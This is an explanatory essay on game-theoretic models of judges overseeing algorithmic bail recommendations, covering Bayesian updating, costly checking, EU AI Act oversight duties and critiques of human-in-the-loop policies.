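# Game-theoretic analysis of human oversight of algorithmic recommendations in legal decisions

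## The judge, the algorithm and the game they play

Courts, parole boards and other legal bodies often consult software before they decide what happens to a person. Usually, an advisory algorithm processes data about the case and gives a score or a recommendation, and a judge makes the final decision. A score estimates the probability of some outcome, such as a missed court date. A recommendation names an action, such as "release" or "detain", and usually comes from applying a cut-off to a score. Lawmakers call the judge's role "human oversight" and count on it to catch the software's mistakes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, gives a way to work out when that confidence is justified.

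At a bail hearing, a judge must decide whether a defendant arrested for theft will wait at home or in jail for a trial two months away. An algorithm recommends detention. The judge also knows that the defendant's brother has offered to drive the defendant to court, which is not in the algorithm's data. The judge may follow the recommendation or override it, and either choice can turn out wrong. Misconduct here means missing the court date or committing a new offence. A wrongful detention jails someone who would not have committed misconduct, and a wrongful release frees someone who then does.

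### Who the players are

A game has players, a set of strategies open to each, and payoffs that measure how good or bad each result is for each player. The judge is a player, but the algorithm is an unusual one because it has no stake in outcomes such as a defendant absconding. Where a model gives the algorithm payoffs, they represent the aims of its designer, meaning whoever chooses how it turns data into advice. The designer may be a court administration, a legislature or a private vendor.

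The economic model of McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, sets this out cleanly. The game is between the designer and the judge, and the algorithm is the designer's move. Play runs in four steps:

1. The designer picks a rule that turns the machine's data into "release" or "detain".
2. A case arrives. Some of its facts are open to both sides, some only to the judge and some only to the machine.
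3. The judge sees the shared facts, the judge's own facts and the recommendation, and then decides.
4. The outcome follows, and designer and judge each bear their losses.

Both sides know from the start how facts and outcomes hang together statistically, which is generous to any real judge.

Other models leave out the designer and treat the recommendation like a thermometer reading. The judge then faces a one-player decision problem, which is not strictly a game. This simplification is fair if nobody built the rule with the judge's reaction in mind, but poor if a vendor lowers the cut-off for "detain" because it fears headlines about released defendants.

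A strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for everything the player might see. A judge who looks only at the recommendation has four: always release, always detain, follow the recommendation, or do the opposite. Adding one yes-or-no observation, such as whether a relative is in court, raises the number to sixteen. Most of these are silly, but a rule that the judge may override the recommendation allows all of them, so the rule alone is little help in predicting what the judge will do.

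### The release threshold

In the bail hearing, a wrongful detention carries a loss of 1, a wrongful release a loss of 3, and a correct decision no loss. The 3-to-1 ratio is an assumption, and people disagree about the true one. The ratio also does not reflect how differently the two errors can be observed. A wrongful release becomes known when the defendant fails to appear, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

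Write *c_I* for the cost of wrongful detention, *c_II* for the cost of wrongful release, and *p* for the probability of misconduct if the judge releases. Releasing goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *p* × *c_II*. Detaining goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *c_I*. The two are equal when

*p* = *c_I* / (*c_I* + *c_II*),

which is the formula McLaughlin and Spiess use for their judge. With costs of 1 and 3 it gives 1/4. This is the release threshold: the judge releases when the probability of misconduct is 25% or less and detains when it is higher. Equal costs would put the threshold at 50%, and a wrongful release nine times as costly as a wrongful detention would put it at 10%. Two people who agree entirely about the risk a defendant poses can therefore still disagree about bail.

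### Private information and updating

The judge now has to estimate *p* from the evidence. Private information is information about the case that one party has and the other does not. Here the judge's is the brother in the second row, and the algorithm's is whatever pattern it draws from thousands of earlier cases. Bayesian updating is the rule for combining such pieces of evidence. It starts with how common misconduct is, then adjusts for how much more often each piece of evidence appears among defendants who go on to commit misconduct than among the rest.

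Suppose that of 1,000 defendants like this one, 200 would commit misconduct if released and 800 would not. Suppose also that the algorithm recommends detention for 120 of the 200 and, mistakenly, for 160 of the 800. Of the 280 defendants it recommends detaining, 120 would commit misconduct. A recommendation to detain therefore raises the judge's estimate of the probability of misconduct from 20% to about 43%. This is well over the threshold, so a judge with no other information should detain the defendant.

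But suppose that, whatever the algorithm recommends, a relative comes to court for only one in five of the defendants who would commit misconduct and three in five of the others. Among the 280, a relative then comes for 24 of the 120 who would commit misconduct and 96 of the 160 who would not. That makes 120 defendants with a relative in court, including the one in the hearing, and 24 of them, or 20%, would commit misconduct. The judge should therefore override the recommendation, even though it was right on the data the algorithm had.

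Whether the judge can rely on such a recommendation depends on how the designer behaves. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. This example leaves the brother aside and assumes that the designer bears the same losses as the judge. The designer can build either the tool just described or one that prints "detain" for everybody. If the designer builds the informative tool and the judge follows it, total losses over 1,000 cases are 400, from 160 wrongful detentions with a loss of 1 each and 80 wrongful releases with a loss of 3 each. This is an equilibrium because neither the designer nor the judge can reduce the losses by changing strategy alone.

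There is a second, worse equilibrium. The designer builds the lazy tool, and the judge ignores it and releases everyone, at a loss of 600. A better tool would change nothing if the judge ignored it, and the judge has no reason to look at a screen that always shows "detain". McLaughlin and Spiess rule this out by having the designer move first and the judge know which rule the designer chose. A judge who knows the tool is informative will use it, so the designer builds an informative tool. Without that knowledge, the bad equilibrium is possible again, even if the designer and judge want exactly the same thing.

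### When more information cannot hurt

With the same figures, here is the best a judge can do with each set of evidence.

| What the judge uses | Best plan | Loss per 1,000 defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 20% base rate | Release everyone | 600 |
| Whether a relative is in court | Detain if no relative comes | 440 |
| The recommendation | Follow it | 400 |
| Both | Detain only if the recommendation is "detain" and no relative comes | 376 |

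The loss never rises as evidence is added, because a judge can always ignore an extra piece of information. Every earlier plan remains available, so the best plan cannot be worse than before.

This is the easy part of a much stronger theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever their losses, exactly when the other source is a garbled version of the first. A recommendation made by applying a cut-off to a score is a garbled version of that score, since it reduces a whole scale of probabilities to two possible recommendations. So a rational judge who sees the score can never do worse than one who sees only the recommendation, which is a simple argument for telling judges everything.

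The argument depends on there being one rational decision-maker, fixed payoffs and effortless attention. For a judge with an advisory algorithm, these conditions amount to four assumptions, and most of the theory of algorithmic advice is about what happens when one of them fails.

The judge has to weigh private information by how well it predicts whether a defendant will abscond. The brother's offer deserves weight because relatives turn up less often for defendants who abscond. A judge who gives the same weight to a firm handshake, which predicts nothing, will override sound recommendations and do worse than a judge who follows them.

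In the example, finding out about relatives is useful only after a "detain" recommendation, because after a "release" the judge releases whatever the answer. Over the 280 "detain" cases, finding out reduces the total loss by 24 units, or about 0.09 per case. If the time and effort of verifying a recommendation add more than that to the judge's loss per case, a perfectly rational judge stops checking.

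The easy argument above assumes that payoffs do not depend on the advice. In the example, a wrongful release carries a loss of 3 whatever the algorithm recommended. A real judge may suffer more if newspapers can report that the court released the defendant against an explicit warning. This extra personal loss is called an override penalty. With such a penalty the argument fails, because the judge can no longer ignore the recommendation without risking an additional loss.

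Finally, the adviser has to share the judge's aims. A designer who weighs a wrongful release nine times as heavily as a wrongful detention wants to detain everyone whose risk is above 10%, including many defendants the judge would rather release. A judge who knows this can discount the advice and be no worse off than without it. But the meaning of "detain" now depends on how the designer expects the judge to interpret it, and if the designer gets better data, the judge may learn nothing from it.

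### Disclosure and documentation

Legislators can respond to these failures with two kinds of rule that are easy to confuse. A disclosure rule requires revealing facts about the algorithm or its use to the judge, the parties, a regulator or the public. A documentation rule requires keeping a record, such as a log, a technical file or written reasons, that others can later inspect.

Disclosure changes what a player knows. Telling the judge the algorithm's error rates, or telling the defence that a score was in the file, matters only if the person told can use the information. *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case about a sentence informed by a proprietary risk score, was largely about this. Documentation changes the judge's payoffs at the hearing, and it can work even if nobody ever opens the record, because a judge who must write down why the court followed or overrode a recommendation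 knows that an appeal court might read the reasons. If only overrides require written reasons, however, documentation can change the payoffs in the wrong direction by making it easier to follow the algorithm than to override it.

Either duty can exist without the other. A court can announce that it uses a tool but keep no log of how it does so, or it can keep a complete log under seal.

### The legal duty of human oversight

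Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the firms or bodies that put a system on the market or into service, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

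In the bail hearing, Article 14 guarantees that overriding the algorithm is one of the judge's strategies, and it tries to improve the judge's information. It does little to change the payoffs, because it doesn't directly reduce the effort of checking a recommendation or protect a judge whose override turns out badly. The Act separately requires institutions that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on how courts might meet that requirement, concludes that oversight is too big a job for the judges who use the system to do alone.

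Tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts, are high-risk under point 8(a) of the Act's Annex III. *Recital 61* in the Act's preamble, reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives the reasons: the possible effect on democracy, the rule of law, individual freedoms and the right to a fair trial, and the risks of bias, error and opacity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, place tools that estimate reoffending for criminal courts under point 6(d), in the law enforcement part of the list. Because these tools profile individuals, they cannot use the Act's exemption for minor or preparatory tasks. All the draft's examples under point 6(d) concern offending, so a score that predicts only missed court dates fits it less neatly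 and might have to be classified under point 8(a).

Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect" on whether a listed use is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the category simply by adding a human reviewer. The law requires that a judge be able to override a high-risk tool, but this power does not lower the tool's risk classification.

None of these duties binds a court yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act generally covers systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a risk tool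 in 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. Most of the standards are still in development. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan when the critique appeared, thinks the whole approach rests on an untested premise. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm gives its output. The standard example is a judge deciding whether to follow a pretrial recommendation. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance,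 and ten concerned two disputed families of risk tools, one of them in criminal justice. The documents invoke rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight protects either. Those that do mention research mostly do so to warn that people over-rely on algorithmic advice. Article 14 follows the same pattern, with a clause that identifies automation bias and calls for overseers to be able to keep it in mind.

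Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, and reads the vast majority of the research as showing this. Green also argues that a rule permitting an algorithm so long as a human makes the final decision helps agencies and vendors justify adopting bad tools, and shifts the blame to the human when something goes wrong. European data protection law contains a rule of this kind. It restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a human at the end of the process takes a decision outside the restriction. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human does not take a system out of the high-risk classification in the AI Act, but the guidelines do not change who gets blamed.

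Green would keep human oversight of algorithms but put the burden of proof on the agencies that want to use them. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification.

The complaint about missing evidence is the stronger part of this, because the survey bears on it directly. The claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms covers several failures. A judge may follow a bad recommendation because they cannot see the error, because looking for it takes time the court does not have, or because a mistake does more harm to their career if they made it against the algorithm's advice. All three would look the same in a log of decisions. Training might help with the first, but it would do nothing for a judge who already sees the error and has good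 private reasons not to correct it.

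## First view: the judge adds information the algorithm lacks

The best argument for letting a judge overrule an algorithm is that each has evidence the other lacks. The judge hears the defendant and may learn, for example, that a brother can drive the defendant to court, while the algorithm draws on more past cases than any judge could remember. A decision that uses both kinds of evidence should therefore be better than one that uses either alone.

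In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) describe how an algorithm applies the same fixed list of inputs to everyone, while a hearing lets people explain unusual circumstances to a judge, who may ask one defendant about work shifts and another about a sick parent. The standard illustration is a formula that predicts who will go to the cinema next week. Even if the formula is very good, anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg will make a better prediction about that person.

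### Two signals and one decision

In a simplified bail example, McLaughlin and Spiess summarize the judge's evidence as a number *H* and the algorithm's as a number *M*. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Release goes badly exactly when *H* + *M* is at least 1, so a defendant with *H* = 0.7 is safe to release if *M* = 0.2 but not if *M* = 0.4.

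A judge deciding alone knows only *H*. Release goes badly if *M* is at least 1 − *H*, which has probability *H*, so *H* is the judge's estimate of the risk. A wrongful release carries a loss of 3 and a wrongful detention a loss of 1, so the judge releases when *H* is at most 1/4. If defendants are points in a square, with *H* along the bottom and *M* up the side, areas are probabilities. Wrongful releases fill a triangle with two sides of 1/4 and an area of 1/32. Wrongful detentions fill a triangle with two sides of 3/4 and an area of 9/32. The expected loss per defendant is 3 × 1/32 + 1 × 9/32 = 0.375.

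Next, let the algorithm pass on a single bit: "release" if *M* is at most 1/2, and "detain" otherwise.

- After "release", the judge knows that *M* is in the bottom half. Release cannot go badly if *H* is below 1/2. Above that the risk is 2*H* − 1, which reaches 25% at *H* = 0.625.
- After "detain", *M* is in the top half. The risk is 2*H* until it hits 100%, and it reaches 25% at *H* = 0.125.

The judge therefore releases up to 0.625 after one recommendation and only up to 0.125 after the other. Each recommendation leaves two small triangles of error, one for wrongful releases, with sides of 1/8 and an area of 1/128, and one for wrongful detentions, with sides of 3/8 and an area of 9/128. Because wrongful releases count three times as much, the loss is 12/128 for each recommendation. The total is 0.1875, half the loss without the one-bit recommendation.

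The same geometry gives the loss for other arrangements.

| Who decides, and on what | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Judge who always obeys a recommendation that splits *M* at 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Judge alone, using *H* | 0.375 |
| Algorithm alone, detaining when *M* is above 1/4 | 0.375 |
| Judge with *H* and a recommendation that splits *M* at 1/4 | 0.234 |
| Judge with *H* and a recommendation that splits *M* at 1/2 | 0.1875 |
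| Judge with *H* and the exact value of *M* | 0 |

A judge who always follows the algorithm does no better than one who detains everybody. The good result depends on the judge overriding a quarter of all recommendations, by detaining three in eight of the defendants recommended for release and releasing one in eight of those recommended for detention. An official who assessed the court by how often it agreed with the algorithm would mistake these overrides for a problem.

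The table also shows that the best advice differs from the best decision. An algorithm deciding alone should detain above 1/4. When it advises a judge who will add *H*, it should split at 1/2 instead, because that leaves the judge less uncertain about *M* than passing on the decision it would have made alone.

The example makes favorable assumptions about both the judge and the algorithm. Two numbers fully determine the outcome, whereas real defendants may miss court because of chance events such as a missed bus. The judge also reads *H* as a correct probability, and court evidence is needed to tell whether real judges' overrides are nearly as accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess's more general results on designing recommendations also assume that the judge's and the algorithm's remaining evidence is independent once both have accounted for the facts they share.

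### How much a hearing can add

Iakovlev and Liang's main result goes against the broken-leg argument, that a human may know an important fact the algorithm lacks. In their model, the person being evaluated tells the human whichever facts help most, up to the number a human can take in. The algorithm uses many more facts but cannot tailor them to the person. If the person does not know beforehand how the extra facts bear on the outcome, the expected benefit of choosing them shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. Under mild conditions, if the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm uses 90%, 14 facts are enough for someone who wants an accurate evaluation to prefer the algorithm. This is because when an outcome depends on how many facts interact in complicated ways, learning a few of them should change a sensible evaluator's estimate only a little.

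The result can fail when only a few facts matter, or when people know in advance what a fact means. The broken leg is a fact of this kind, and so is the brother's car. So the case for the hearing looks strong for plain, decisive facts and weak for an impression of character that the judge pieces together from twenty small cues. (Iakovlev and Liang compare a human with an algorithm, not a human who also has the algorithm's advice, so even a small benefit from context could still be worth having.)

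A human's extra information also has to be able to move the estimate across the threshold for action, or it has no value for the decision, as Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They then combined five radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with a classifier's estimates. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, readings that added more predictive information also tended to add more decision value, with an average correlation of 0.48. They then changed the weights to move the threshold to 5/6, where the classifier's estimates seldom fell. Among the tenth of cases where reader and classifier disagreed most, the reading now had no estimated decision value in 97%, even though the readers and images were the same. In a bail court with a 25% threshold, a hearing is likewise most valuable for defendants whose risk, as estimated by the algorithm,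 is close enough to 25% for something said in court to change the decision.

### Counting the same fact twice

To combine the two signals, the judge has to know which facts the algorithm used. In the running example, a "detain" recommendation together with a relative in court left the risk at 20%, so the judge released the defendant. Suppose the file also shows that the defendant missed a court date two years ago, and suppose such a record is 1.5 times as common among defendants who later commit misconduct as among the rest.

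If the algorithm did not use the record, the record is new evidence. It raises the odds of misconduct from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or a risk of 27%, and the judge should detain. If the recommendation already reflects everything the record reveals about risk, the estimate should stay at 20% and the judge should release. The judge sees the same defendant, file and recommendation in both cases. A judge who does not know the algorithm's inputs and mistakes the record for new evidence counts it twice and wrongly detains the defendant. Economists call this error correlation neglect.

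Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83% after two independent flags. But if the algorithm's flag repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan, the probability stays at 6.5%.

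Amin and colleagues measure the overlap, λ, as the share of the algorithm's cues that the human already has. They work out what happens to someone who treats all evidence as independent and has to estimate a quantity. If λ is below 1/2, the algorithm always helps. Above 1/2, a weak algorithm makes this person worse than no algorithm, because it repeats more than it adds. It starts to help only when its precision exceeds

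(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1),

where τ_H is the precision of the human's own evidence and τ₀ the precision of what was known before either of them looked. If τ₀ and τ_H are equal and λ is 3/4, the algorithm has to be as precise as the human before it helps at all, and beyond that point it does better on its own than the two do together.

Distrusting the algorithm gives some protection against double counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that in yes-or-no decisions, a more capable algorithm can make a person who double counts less accurate. For someone who gives the algorithm full weight, this can happen once the overlap passes 50%. Using data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, the paper estimates that people gave the chatbot only about 0.285 of the weight its advice warranted. By the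 paper's formula, that raises the threshold to an overlap of about 86%. The chatbots still raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, so double counting does not always cancel the benefit of advice.

The results for professionals are worse. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an algorithm's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. The clinical history, which the algorithm lacked, made the radiologists more accurate. The predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, even though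 both were based partly on the same image. The predictions improved accuracy when the algorithm was confident and reduced it when the algorithm was uncertain.

This experiment supports the first view's premise that people have useful information the software lacks, but undercuts its conclusion that giving them the software's output improves their decisions. The experiment studied radiologists, not judges, but a judge and a bail algorithm often both have the defendant's record, so judges can make the same mistake.

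### Why error rates are not enough

The judge must also know how accurate the algorithm's recommendations are. In the running example, a defendant with a "detain" recommendation has a risk of 43%. If the algorithm wrongly recommended detention for 320 of the 800 harmless defendants instead of 160, that risk would be only 27%.

Knowing how reliable each source is does not determine how to combine them. In the earlier example, *H* and *M* could both be 0.3. Each is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the defendants given a 30% risk would commit misconduct. Each is also over the threshold, so either one alone would justify detention. But 0.3 + 0.3 is less than 1, so this defendant is certain to be safe. If the judge and the algorithm had instead read the same file and reached 30% for the same reasons, the risk would be 30%, and the judge should detain. No rule that uses only the two percentages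 can be right in both situations.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result of this kind for the case where both kinds of error count equally. Any fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no will, in some settings, do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule in effect always defers to the same party. The one exception is that a rule can safely follow a party who is certain, because no further evidence can undermine a calibrated probability of 0% or 100%. The judge can therefore safely correct only the errors that are beyond doubt.

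A judge can make better use of an algorithm if she knows a little about how its errors relate to her own. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a decision-maker who is unsure how good the algorithm is. If its output tracks the truth to at least some known degree, and its errors do not tend to coincide with the human's, there is a cautious way of using it that always helps. If the errors do tend to coincide, this is guaranteed only when the algorithm is good enough and the human bad enough to compensate. On forecasting and social science benchmarks, they found that the errors of people and language models did tend to coincide. Courts would struggle to find out whether the same is true of judges and their algorithms, because they never learn what detained defendants would have done if released.

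### The disclosure rule that follows

If the judge's role is to combine two bodies of evidence, the judge needs the information required to combine them before deciding. That starts with a list of the facts the algorithm used in this case and any obvious ones it left out. In the example of the missed court date, the choice between release and detention depends entirely on this list.

The judge should see the score as well as the recommendation. In the two-signal example, dividing *M* into *k* equal bands reduces the loss to 0.375/*k*. With ten bands the loss is 0.0375, a fifth of the loss when the judge sees only "release" or "detain". If the judge gets only a recommendation, it should come with the cut-off used to produce it.

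Error rates for similar defendants come next. The most useful figures would show how often the algorithm is right when judges already lean towards release and how often it is right when they lean towards detention, because these would give some indication of the overlap. They are also the hardest to get, since a court would have to collect judges' own estimates before showing them the score. The source code would be of very little help to a judge in a hearing, though it may be useful to others.

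### Discretion as a way to get information

So far, the judge has been valuable only for having useful evidence. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives a reason to keep a human in the system even if the human is no more accurate than the algorithm. Someone else has the information, and the chance of facing a human changes what that person says.

Suppose the informed party is a defendant who knows whether they are a good or a bad risk. The defendant makes a claim that nobody can check, and faces no penalty for lying. The decision is a number between 0 and 1, which in a bail court could be a scale of conditions from detention (0) to unconditional release (1). The defendant wants the highest number possible, whatever their actual risk. With probability χ (chi), a rule fixed in advance sets the number based on the claim. Otherwise, a human chooses it freely after working out what the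 claim reveals. Iakovlev interprets χ as the share of cases that an algorithm decides.

Under full automation, χ is 1. If the rule treats "I am a good risk" better than "I am a bad risk", every defendant says the first and the court learns nothing. Defendants will make different claims only if the rule leaves them equally well off whichever they make. But then they have no reason to tell the truth and may as well choose at random, and a fixed rule applied to random claims cannot beat the no-communication payoff, which the court gets by choosing the best single action without asking. Truthful reports are also possible under full automation, which can do very well with them, but the court cannot count on getting them.

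Now set χ to 1/2, and let the rule give 1 to "good risk" and 0 to "bad risk". Write *a*(good) and *a*(bad) for the human's responses to the two claims. The defendant can expect

- ½ × 1 + ½ × *a*(good) from saying "good risk", and
- ½ × 0 + ½ × *a*(bad) from saying "bad risk".

If defendants make both claims, both must benefit them equally, so *a*(bad) − *a*(good) = 1. Since both responses lie between 0 and 1, *a*(bad) must be 1 and *a*(good) must be 0. In Iakovlev's example, the human chooses 1 only when certain that the defendant is a good risk, and 0 only when certain of the opposite. So every good risk must be saying "bad risk" and every bad risk "good risk", which reveals each defendant's true type. Random claims cannot be an equilibrium, because the human would respond to both claims in the same way and the rule's reward would then lead every defendant to say "good risk".

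The example shows that this clever approach can reveal the human's information, but not that the court gains from it. The human gets every case right, but the rule gets every case wrong. With the running example's losses, if 200 in 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct, the rule's half of the cases produces a loss of 700, compared with 600 from releasing everybody without asking the human.

Gains are possible when χ is close to 1. The rule then needs only a tiny gap between its rewards for the two claims (about 0.01 when χ is 0.99), so the gap does little harm. To benefit from the claims, the rule must still respond to them differently while leaving the defendant almost indifferent between them. Iakovlev illustrates this with an auditor scoring banks. A bank that claims high standards gets the top score with probability 1/3 and otherwise zero, while a bank that admits to low standards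 gets a certain 1/9. A suitably risk-averse bank values the two equally. If 40% of banks have high standards and all banks are truthful, the auditor's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.67. The equivalent in a bail court would be to detain, by lottery, two thirds of the defendants the court believes to be good risks, which would be hard to justify in written reasons.

Even where lotteries are acceptable, the guaranteed gains may be small. In Iakovlev's two insurance examples, the guaranteed payoff rises from about 0.21 to 0.23 in one and from 0.238 to 0.24 in the other.

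The guarantee also has a large exception. If everyone says "good risk", nobody gains by saying anything else, so this is also an equilibrium. Iakovlev excludes it, citing evidence that people tend to avoid such strategies, but acknowledges that no mechanism of this type can eliminate it. For bail, it seems the most likely equilibrium. A reliable defendant with a lawyer would not claim to be planning to abscond and rely on the judge to infer the opposite. Swapping the labels would make the claims honest, but then the algorithm would have to punish people for truthfully saying that they are good risks.

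The assumption that defendants all want the same thing, whatever their risk, is easier to accept, but it doesn't always hold. A refundable bond is cheaper for someone who intends to return to court, so a fixed rule that offers a choice between a bond and strict supervision might separate good risks from bad ones with no human involved. Many claims in court can also be checked. For example, the judge can ask the brother to stand up. If the judge can only release or detain, with a threshold of 25%, the claims need only be informative enough to put the two groups on opposite sides of that threshold.

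Even if all its assumptions held, the model would support an automated system with occasional human decisions that defendants cannot predict, not a judge deciding every case. When χ is 0, random claims are again an equilibrium, and the court is guaranteed no better outcome than under full automation. A bail court would resemble the system the model supports only if its judge signed most recommendations unread and considered the rest properly. In Iakovlev's model, the court chooses in advance what share of cases the judge decides, but in practice that share would depend on how much effort it takes the judge to review a case.

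## Second view: checking is costly, so judges may rationally approve without looking

The first view assumes that the judge gets private information without effort. But somebody has to find out whether the brother has a car, and whether the missed court date in the file belongs to this defendant or to another person with the same name. That takes minutes the court may need for the next hearing. In the running example, a judge whose checking cost is above 0.09 per "detain" case does best to approve the recommendation without checking. A judge who understands the software perfectly well can sensibly make this choice, even though from outside it looks like the automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act warns about.

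### The deferral condition

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reduce the choice to its simplest form. A person receives advice from an AI and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A correct final answer earns a reward γ and a wrong one a penalty β. Solving the problem alone also costs effort λ, whether or not the answer turns out right. If the AI is right with probability *P_AI* and the person with probability *P_H*, accepting is worth *P_AI*(γ + β) − β, and solving is worth *P_H*(γ + β) − β − λ. The person therefore accepts when

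*P_AI* ≥ *P_H* − λ/(γ + β).

The last term is the effort cost relative to the stakes. Suppose a judge decides 90% of cases correctly after working through the file, and an algorithm gets 80% right. If a right decision is worth 2 more to the judge than a wrong one, and the effort cost of working through the file is 0.3, that effort is worth 0.3/2, or 15 percentage points of accuracy. The judge will therefore defer to any algorithm that is right at least 75% of the time, including this one, and the court loses 10 points of accuracy.

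The judge in this example knows both accuracy rates exactly, so a training course on the algorithm's error rate would change nothing.

Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but that depends on what the judge and the public each have at stake. If the judge would spend the saved time on another defendant who needs it just as much, giving up 10 points of accuracy to save effort worth 15 is a good trade for everyone. It becomes a bad trade when the judge has less at stake than the public. If a wrong decision harms the public three times as much as it harms the judge, the same effort is worth only 5 points to the public, and the judge should have read the file. The formula also assumes that the judge uses either the file or the recommendation. A judge who reads the file can use both, which may raise accuracy above 90% and make reading more worthwhile than the formula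 suggests.

One remedy is to pay for effort. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for each problem the person solves correctly without accepting the advice. The distortion disappears when θ = λ/*P_H*, which is one third in the example. They tested this on 180 people, who each classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help and could earn at most £1.80. One group got 6p per correct answer. A second got 3p, plus another 3p for any correct answer reached independently. A third got 3p, plus a 6p bonus that applied only to images where the AI had low confidence. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the results of people and AI together. The flat 3p bonus led people to sacrifice accuracy to earn it.

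A court could hardly copy the payment, because it would have to know which independent decisions were correct, and it never learns this for the defendants it detains. Rewarding every override, correct or not, would repeat the mistake of the flat bonus. A court could more easily copy the targeting by setting aside time for a full review only where the algorithm is unsure.

### Formal and real authority

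*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains what happens to a judge's legal power when the judge stops checking recommendations. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects, and neither knows at first which is which. At least one would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random. Each can work to become informed, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

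An informed superior picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes. An uninformed superior "rubber-stamps" the proposal, since any other project might be disastrous. She has the right to overrule the subordinate in both cases, but the subordinate has real authority when she is uninformed.

The superior's effort follows from the condition

(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

Here *B* is the value of her best project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favorite, and *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more effort. The left side is her gain from being informed rather than waiting for a proposal. Suppose *B* is 1 and the cost of a little more effort equals *E*. She then becomes informed half the time if waiting would give her half the value of the best project, and one time in ten if it would give her 90%. So a good adviser gains real authority without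 any change in the rules, and a statute that gives the judge the last word settles only who has formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions and a superior with too many subordinates to supervise. Both conditions are present in a busy bail court. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this shift, because a subordinate who expects fewer vetoes puts more work into finding good projects. That benefit doesn't apply to software, because a judge's inattention doesn't change how the software produces its recommendations.

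Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to an organization that has both a human worker and an AI. The AI finds the organization's best option with probability *E* at no extra cost, and otherwise makes no recommendation. The human can also search, with some effort. When the human has the final say, the effort satisfies

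(1 − *E*β)*b* = *g*′(*e*),

where *b* is what the human gains from the human's own favorite option and β is the fraction of it that the AI's choice would provide. A more capable AI is a better fallback, so effort drops as *E* rises. If the AI has the final say, effort is lower still, and the human is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

This can make a better AI a bad purchase. Let each side get 80% of its maximum from the other's favorite option, set the maximum at 1, and again let the cost of a little more effort equal the amount of effort. With the human holding the final say, Athey and colleagues' formulas then give these values:

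| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Chance that the human finds an option | Value to the organization |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 36% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 28% | 0.87 |

The AI in the second row never recommends anything bad, but the organization is worse off than with no AI because the human searches less and the AI does not fully compensate. The effect is close to its worst in this example because the human never fails when working alone. In the general model, the organization always prefers the more capable AI if the human's aims differ enough from the organization's, or if the human's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

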